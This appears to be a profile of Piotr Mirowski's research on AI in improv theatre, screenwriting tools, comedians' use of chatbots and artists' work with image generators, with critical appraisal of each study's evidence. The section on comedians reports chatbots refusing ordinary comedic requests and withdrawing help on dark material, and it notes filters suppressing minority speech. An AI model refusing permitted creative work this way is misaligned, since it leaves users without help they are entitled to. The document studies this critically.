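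Actors disagreed about how well this worked. One was impressed that A.L.Ex could rap better than they could under pressure, and another compared a long scene with it to working with a five-year-old. Curating was also hard, because the curator had to follow the scene while reading a stream of lines that arrived late, and did not always pick the most suitable one. In a small cast, an offstage actor had to do this job and lost the chance to watch the scene and think.

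Spectators could fill in an anonymous online survey through a QR code that the company showed before and after each performance. The company received 150 responses, about one for every twelve spectators. Every respondent answered the first five questions, but the later ones averaged 109 answers. The company also collected 21 responses from actors. It did not ask spectators for their age, gender or background, partly because spectators had only minutes to leave before the next show.

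The respondents were not very impressed by the AI as an actor. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated it 33 on average for natural communication and 76 for seeming ignorant of the scenes. Still, more than half thought it responded to what was happening on stage. When asked what they had mostly done during the show, they chose watching the improvisers work around the robot's limitations more often than laughing at or with the robot.

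Mirowski told Reuters in 2026 that, after the show, audiences were more enthusiastic about AI as a tool for human creativity and "less positive about AI being an autonomous storyteller by itself". He called this "encouraging as technologists and reassuring as artists".

The evidence for this is thin. Respondents were asked to complete the sentence "After watching the show" with a single answer. Thirty-seven per cent said they were more excited about using AI tools for creativity, and 16 per cent said they were more optimistic about robots as storytellers, or roughly 40 and 17 people if about 109 answered. The paper's discussion describes a majority as more excited about AI as a creative partner and less optimistic about it as a storyteller. But 37 per cent is not a majority, and because each person could give only one answer, "more excited" and "less optimistic" could not both have been majority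 choices.

The 16 per cent figure also does not show that audiences had cooled on AI storytellers. The other 84 per cent includes everyone who chose the answer about tools, and some of them may have become more optimistic about storytelling too, but the survey had no way to record that. Because it did not ask the same question before the show, any change is the respondents' own estimate. The first half of Mirowski's summary fairly describes a sizeable minority, but the second half goes beyond the published figures.

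The survey also probably reached few people who dislike AI or have no interest in it, because the main reason respondents gave for coming was curiosity about robots and AI, well ahead of love of improv. Those who spent five minutes on a survey that invited them to "Help us do real science!" were probably keener than the rest of the audience. Branch and colleagues offer the results for discussion and not as statistically significant claims. The survey is useful for that purpose, because the company learned from it that spectators noticed when the AI lost track of a scene. To find out whether the show changes minds, the company would need to question the same people before and after it, and compare them with people who had seen an ordinary improv show.

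### What a stage can test

Mirowski, Branch and Mathewson (2025) argue in *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* that researchers should judge comedy systems in front of live theatre audiences, who have bought tickets and expect a good time. The usual alternative is to pay people online to rate jokes, but those raters have little stake in the result and see the text without its context.

Their strongest argument is about timing. A written benchmark gives a joke the same score whether it took a tenth of a second or ten seconds to produce. On stage, the delay can ruin the joke, and Improbotics actors came to believe that audiences preferred a quick line to a better one that arrived late. Live shows also test whether a performer can make a line work with voice and movement, and whether the system can adjust to the audience. Since 2019, Naomi Fitter, a robotics researcher in Oregon, has run comedy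 nights with a robot that listens for laughter and times its jokes accordingly.

Laughter at an Improbotics show is hard to interpret because the company trains its actors to make bad lines work. Improv audiences also forgive failure more readily than most. Mirowski and colleagues suspect that audiences at the early robot shows were partly responding to the novelty of the idea. A live show is a good way to discover problems that a benchmark would miss, such as delay. It is much less useful for comparing two language models, unless the same cast performs with both and does not know which one it is using.

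### From RoboTales to Artificial Reality

In 2024 Improbotics replaced the earpiece with augmented-reality glasses that display several AI-generated lines in the actor's view. The Cyborg now also does the curator's job, reading the lines and choosing one while trying to keep eye contact with the other actors. Mirowski told Confino that AI was not an oracle but "a stochastic parrot generating answers all the time", and that it was up to the human to choose the best one. "Stochastic parrot" is a critical term for a language model that strings likely words together without understanding them.

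*RoboTales*, which ran at the Edinburgh Fringe from 30 July to 17 August 2025, moved the AI from acting towards directing. Mirowski spent months writing software that analysed a transcript of the scene and suggested ways to continue the story. Spectators voted on their phones, and the actors performed the winning choice. In *Edinburgh Fringe Chats (#37): Piotr Mirowski, IMPROBOTICS* (Emmie, 2025), he said the AI sometimes helped by keeping track of characters and plot in a long story, which the first A.L.Ex could not do.

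Critics have disagreed about whether the AI improves the shows. Branch and colleagues quote a 2023 review that credited the robot with almost all the laughs and wanted more of it. After a preview of *RoboTales*, the critic Ed Fortune praised the "extremely talented improvisers" in *IMPROBOTICS PRESENTS* but called the AI "a dead weight". He thought slips of paper would have supplied the prompts faster and more cheaply. He also saw technical faults that the company might have fixed before opening, but he expected the AI to hold the cast back even when everything worked.

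On 2 July 2026 Mirowski and Heather Knight hosted Robot Fringe, an evening of robot performance at Senate House in London, as part of an academic conference on social robotics. Knight, a roboticist, had put a joke-telling robot on stage in 2010, with cameras that tracked the audience's reactions and helped choose the next joke. According to Holly (2026), in *Summer Rewind*, the two curated ten acts, including an a cappella trio of robots. Mirowski said they wanted to create a space for artists who love tinkering with robots.

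Improbotics' latest show, *Artificial Reality*, is much less friendly to AI. The company said its earlier shows had tried to build bridges between people and AI, and that this year "it was time to burn all of those bridges". The show parodies reality television, with the audience acting as the producers and contestants losing their places to AI versions of themselves or to fake celebrities. It premiered in Brighton in May 2026 and ran in Edinburgh in the second half of August. Komedia (2026), the Brighton venue, names the writers as Alex Newson, Jillian Ellis, Kelsey Yuhara and Kimane Juneau. Mirowski and Branch developed the technology.

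Mirowski told Reuters that the writers had not used AI to write the show's structure. During the performance, deepfakes and generated video create the celebrities, and a chatbot sends lines to an actor's glasses. He said that adding AI meant adding a human to the company, which then had 11 people and was bringing in a full-time AI operator.

Bush (2026) gave the Edinburgh run two stars out of five in *Fringe Review*. He liked the premise and some of the cast, but found it a fairly typical improv show in which much of the technology did not seem to work, including what he took to be an attempt to turn an actor into a celebrity on screen. He wrote that the glasses got laughs, "particularly because they're so slow to respond".

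## Studies with writers, comedians and artists, and his views on the harms of AI

### Dramatron

By 2022, language models could keep a few paragraphs coherent but not a whole play. One reason was that the context window, the text a model can take into account at once, held only about 1,500 words, so a model writing the last scene of a play had no access to the first. Mirowski and Mathewson worked with Jaylen Pittman of Stanford University and Richard Evans of DeepMind to build Dramatron, a writing tool that gets round this limit. Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models*, which they presented at a conference the following year.

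Dramatron produces an outline first and the dialogue last. The writer supplies a log line, the film industry's term for a summary of a story in a sentence or two. The software then sends the language model a series of requests:

1. From the log line, the model generates a title and a list of characters with descriptions.
2. From the log line and the characters, it generates a plot. This is a list of scenes, each with a place, a position in the story's arc (the climax, for example) and a short summary of the action.
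3. From the log line and the name of each place, it generates a description of the location.
4. For each scene, it writes dialogue from the log line, the location, the characters and the summaries of that scene and the one before.

Each request starts with one or more examples, based on Euripides' *Medea* or on science-fiction films, which show the model the format to follow. The outline is short enough to fit in the context window, so the last scene can refer back to the first. At every step, writers can ask for another version, have the model continue, or rewrite the text by hand. They can also go back a step, for instance to remove a character and generate a new plot.

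Dialogue is the weak point. The model generates each scene without access to the dialogue in the others, so it loses any details that the summaries leave out. One tester found the resulting contradictions "jarring".

Fifteen theatre and film professionals were paid £100 an hour to try Dramatron in two-hour sessions. All found it useful for inspiration, and one called it "perfect for writers' block". Of the 13 who filled in a survey afterwards, 12 said the output had surprised them, 11 found the tool helpful and 10 enjoyed using it. Only six were proud of the result, and more than half did not feel the script was theirs.

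People from film and television liked Dramatron better than people from theatre did. Two playwrights said they start from a theme and often find their characters last, so Dramatron made them work backwards. The survey scores are hard to interpret because the team kept changing the tool between sessions in response to complaints. That is a sensible way to develop software, but it means the 13 participants did not all rate the same version.

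Several testers noticed stereotypes. "I am less sexist than the computer", one said. Others pointed out that the protagonists were men and the supporting characters were women, or that a female character was always upset and, unlike the men, wanted nothing. Testers also complained that characters announced their feelings instead of letting the audience work them out.

Testers disagreed about authorship and copying. One thought that reusing published scripts was plagiarism, while another said it could pass as homage in some kinds of theatre. The team had identified three risks beforehand: biased output, copyright infringement and lost work for writers. It responded by involving the writer at every step and being open about where the text came from. Involving the writer helps with bias, because a writer can delete a sexist line, but it protects jobs much less, since a studio could keep one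 writer to supervise the software and dismiss the rest. The two playwrights said that the tool would spare artists from writing formulaic scripts, but that it "also replaces the work opportunities".

In August 2022, Rapid Fire Theatre performed five Dramatron scripts at the Edmonton fringe festival under the title *Plays By Bots*. The director had edited the scripts, and the actors read only the first half of each before improvising the ending. One reviewer wrote that the show "proves that artificial intelligence can in fact write a hit Fringe play", but the director and actors deserve at least part of the credit.

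### Twenty comedians and two chatbots

The model behind Dramatron simply continued whatever text it received. By 2023 most people were using instruction-tuned models such as ChatGPT. Companies make these by having people rate a model's answers and training it to produce the kind they prefer. Those answers are usually polite, useful and inoffensive, qualities that comedy often has to do without.

Mirowski and Juliette Love were joint first authors of *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), written with Mathewson and other colleagues. They recruited 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work and paid them £300 each for a three-hour workshop. Ten took part in person at the Edinburgh Fringe in August 2023 and ten online later that year. The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing with a chatbot, answered questionnaires and then joined an hour-long focus group. The Edinburgh group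 used ChatGPT-3.5, and the online groups chose between two versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

One questionnaire produced a Creativity Support Index, a score for how well a tool supports creative work. It covers exploration, self-expression, absorption in the task, enjoyment, whether the results are worth the effort, and working with other people. For each of these six factors, the comedian rates two statements from 1 to 10. The comedian also compares the factors in pairs, 15 pairs in all, and picks the one that matters more for writing comedy. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the ratings for factor $i$, and $c_i$ is the number of times the comedian picked it, the standard formula is

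$$\text{CSI}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{6}c_i\,(a_i+b_i)$$

The highest possible score is 100. Someone who gave every statement 5.5, the middle of the scale, would score 55.

The comedians' mean score was 54.6, near the middle of the scale, with a standard deviation of 18.1. Mirowski and colleagues call this mediocre. Improvisers, actors and dancers gave higher scores than full-time stand-up comedians. People who had already performed AI-written material also gave higher scores, as did those who wrote in languages other than English. The result for language is surprising because some comedians criticised how the chatbots handled other cultures.

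The mean was 50 in August and 60 in December, and the team found no significant change. That is weak evidence that the chatbots had not improved, because with ten people in each group, the figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 27. The second group also differed from the first in working online and having a choice of chatbots.

In the focus groups, many comedians said the chatbots were good at producing a quick first draft or the structure of a sketch, but that the jokes were poor. One compared the output to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". Another said the only funny thing in the text was the joke they had put in the prompt. Some thought the jokes would never improve, because a chatbot has no life experience to draw on and no information about who is in the audience.

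Refusals also frustrated the comedians. When one asked for a monologue about Asian women, the chatbot replied that it was committed to "a respectful and inclusive environment". Another asked for a monologue from the perspective of a white man and got one. A comedian who writes dark material said the chatbot stopped helping, apparently because it treated the jokes as signs of suicide risk. Several said that comedians need to write the offensive version first and then decide what to cut, and that the chatbots kept them from making that decision.

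Some comedians objected to companies training models on copyrighted work by people such as Sarah Silverman, who was suing over it at the time. One thought the models were overtrained on copyrighted material but would not function as well without it. Another wanted more Black voices in the training data, but a fellow participant asked whether an AI that could imitate a Black comedian would be a good thing.

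### Whose values?

Mirowski and colleagues drew on these complaints to develop a proposal about value alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in accordance with human values. They begin by distinguishing offensive words from harmful speech. A slur can be an attack when an outsider uses it, but a joke or an act of defiance when a member of the targeted group does. A satirist may use ugly language to mock powerful people. Telling these cases apart requires knowing who is speaking, to whom and why.

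A chatbot usually has only the text of the prompt. The people who rate its answers during training do not know the speaker or the audience either, so the model learns one cautious standard for everybody. A filter that treats a word or subject as dangerous especially hinders people who have reason to joke about it, including the minorities it is supposed to protect. Researchers had already found the same problem on social media, where automated filters suppressed posts by drag queens and posts in African-American English.

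The paper therefore proposes that communities, such as comedians and their audiences, should agree on their own norms and train models on examples and feedback from their members. Companies already let customers train models further on their own text, so the harder part is deciding who collects the data, who owns it and who is responsible for the result.

Mirowski and colleagues acknowledge that even a model that understood the context perfectly would not belong to the group, and people might not accept a reclaimed slur from it. They also recognise that a small community might be worse than a large company at preventing harm, and suggest making communities accountable for what their models produce.

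A harder case is a community whose shared norms include contempt for other people. The paper classifies such comedy as hate speech and excludes it from the argument. But somebody has to decide what counts as hate speech, and if the community cannot be trusted to do so, a wider standard has to apply. The proposal is more convincing as a way to loosen a global standard than as a way to replace one.

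It also differs from what some of the comedians asked for, which was to control the filters themselves. A comedian can disagree with their own community as easily as with Google. The paper does recommend giving artists more say over moderation, which is closer to that request and probably simpler to provide.

### How far the comedians' study can be trusted

The sample was small, and Mirowski and colleagues admit that recruiting comedians who already used AI probably biased the results, most likely in the chatbots' favour. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) may have the opposite bias, so neither sample can show what the average artist thinks. Most of the 378 artists in the 2026 survey strongly opposed generative AI, and the paper acknowledges that advertising the survey as being about effects on the workplace may have attracted people with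 stronger objections.

The team had also predicted before the workshops that comedians would complain about stereotypes, censorship, missing context and blandness, and then asked about all four. The team acknowledged that such questions can steer a discussion. The complaints about refusals are more persuasive than the rest because they describe specific events on screen. To protect the comedians' anonymity, the team collected no demographic data, so its conclusions about minorities depend on what the comedians chose to say about themselves.

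Everyone on the team worked for Google DeepMind, and one of the chatbots was Google's and the other a competitor's. When some comedians asked the researchers which side they were on, they said they wanted to build useful tools and wanted the industry to hear the criticism. The paper is unflattering about both products, and it is hard to see where their employer's interests might have softened the findings. Mirowski and Mathewson also disclosed another interest, as founders of a theatre company that depends on AI.

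The study's biggest gap is the lack of an unfiltered model for comparison. The comedians blamed safety training for much of the blandness, but a model trained to predict likely words might be bland anyway. Mirowski and colleagues also say that more elaborate prompting, like Dramatron's, could have produced better material. Nobody performed the jokes, so the workshops measured how the comedians felt about writing with a chatbot but not whether an audience would laugh.

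The chatbots from 2023 are now obsolete, so the complaints might be too. *Fabula*, the writing tool that Mirowski and others at DeepMind presented in June 2026, shows some of what has changed. Like Dramatron, it works from a plan, but it adds much more detail. For example, it specifies what each character wants in a scene, what is at stake and what stands in the way, which addresses complaints that Dramatron's characters had no motives.

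Mirowski and colleagues tested Fabula with 42 experts, including playwrights, television producers and a few comedians. The writers praised its story structure, and one thought it "terrific" at turning an idea into a workable scene. But they called the prose "generic" and "corny", and Fabula failed to imitate Brecht and Pinter. The team had used a language model to score stories against 63 rules from writing manuals. They concede that penalising inconsistency may also remove the oddities that experienced writers enjoy.

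At the time, Fabula used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team had replaced with newer models by February 2026. So the blandness persisted for at least two years after the chatbots in the comedians' study, but it may not be permanent. The Fabula paper describes an experiment by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), who trained models further on the work of particular authors. In blind tests, judges with graduate-level training in writing found that the models could produce short prose in those authors' styles. This is evidence against some comedians' view that no language model could be original, although imitating a known author is easier than being funny in a new way. It also supports the idea that a model trained for a particular group could be less bland than one trained to suit everybody.

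### Artists from the Persian Gulf

Mirowski's next project with artists, led by Rida Qadri of Google Research, turned from text to images. It borrowed the idea of an "art world" from the sociologist Howard Becker, who argued that art is the work of a network of people, including curators, critics and suppliers as well as artists. If so, the people who will judge, display and explain the work should join artists in evaluating AI tools.

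*AI and Non-Western Art Worlds* (Qadri, Mirowski and Denton, 2025) describes eight weeks of experiments and discussion among artists, art historians and curators. A companion paper, *Dialogue with the Machine and Dialogue with the Art World* (Qadri, Mirowski and colleagues, 2024), explains that three artists and three expert commentators met in a workshop to develop ideas. The artists then worked with image generators of their choice, kept a record of what they did and consulted the commentators along the way. The results were discussed in a second workshop.

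One artist tried to add protest slogans, including "Woman, Life, Freedom", to images of historical Persian carpets and ceramics. The images looked good, but the writing was gibberish. A standard test would count this as a failure to render text, a common fault in image generators at the time. The gibberish reminded the museum curator of nineteenth-century European paintings of the Middle East, whose painters filled in carpet patterns with "squiggle, squiggle, squiggle". For this artist, then, the fault repeated an old habit of treating Persian writing as decoration. The artist considered using the gibberish deliberately to subvert that history.

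Another artist adapted three models, using Instagram photographs of Iranian women, old photographs from an archive about women in Qajar-era Iran, and traditional paintings. Passing images between the three models produced a character who combined all of them. This led to a proposal for a shared library of cultural images that anyone could correct, like Wikipedia. An art historian in the group was wary of this openness and asked why technology needed to know Iran "through and through". The art historian and a different artist worked out an alternative in which a community would keep its own archive and decide who could use it.

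That disagreement is the best argument for the method. Companies often respond to complaints about poor representation by collecting more data, and a survey asking artists whether they felt well represented would probably have encouraged them to do so. The discussion showed that some people would rather be left out of the data, or included only on their own terms.

The study provides only slight evidence about AI in the region. The team found all six participants through personal networks, and their expertise was mostly in Iran, so the study hardly covers the Arab countries of the Gulf. Some participants also co-authored the companion paper, which gave them credit for their ideas but meant they were judging a method they had taken part in. The study had no comparison group of artists who worked alone, so it cannot show how much the discussions added.

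In *Dialogues Between Technologists and the Art Worlds*, a position paper for the British Council, Mirowski and Qadri (2025) concluded from these projects that developers can learn what to fix in a tool by watching how artists work around its faults. They presented this as their personal opinion, not Google's policy.

### His views on AI's harms

In the August 2026 Reuters interview on FBC News, Mirowski said he was "extremely concerned about the way AI is used and deployed". He said that he and many of his colleagues at Improbotics worried about AI's effects on the climate, human cognition, radicalisation and creative jobs. He did not explain how he thought AI would damage cognition or radicalise people.

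He said that a theatre production probably uses a negligible amount of energy, but that deploying AI across every industry could worsen climate change, so people should use it deliberately and only when they need it.

Mirowski thinks AI should let artists do something they could not do without it. He said that the people who deploy AI are responsible for making it "a tool and not a replacement", and that everyone shares this responsibility. He also said that "AI can produce words; but that doesn't mean it produces meaning", and he expects audiences to keep wanting human performers.

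He had gone further a year earlier in his interview with A Youngish Perspective, where he endorsed the poet and programmer Allison Parrish's view that it is a fallacy to think creative labour can be automated. He said people go to the Edinburgh Fringe to connect with the lived experience of vulnerable human beings, which no technology can automate. He also complained that companies had made bland chatbots that were "honest, helpful and harmless" but not necessarily useful for creative work.

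Mirowski's confidence that AI cannot replace artists is compatible with his concern about their jobs, because an employer may decide that a machine's output is good enough even if the machine may be unable to do what a good performer does. The Fringe is the most favourable case for his argument, because spectators there buy tickets to see a particular person. Much other paid creative work is anonymous, and Dramatron's testers thought the tool best suited to formulaic television. Hollywood writers relied on a contract for protection, rather than on audiences. The contract they won after their 2023 strike bars studios from using AI-generated material to undermine a writer's credit.

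In neither interview did Mirowski discuss human extinction or loss of control over AI.

Mirowski signed a joint statement by campaign groups and individuals calling on companies and governments to stop supplying AI for military "kill chains", the steps by which armed forces find, select and attack targets. CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* (2026) gives its publication date as 15 June 2026. Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare* lists him among the individual signatories, with Google DeepMind as his affiliation, and notes that individuals do not necessarily speak for their employers. The statement names Google among the companies with US Department of Defense contracts.

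The statement puts more responsibility on the companies that supply AI than Mirowski did in his comments to Reuters, which were about those who deploy it. It also rejects the safeguard that Dramatron relied on, a human who checks the output. A playwright has time to delete a bad line, but the signatories argue that an officer approving targets in rapid succession may end up approving them without real scrutiny.
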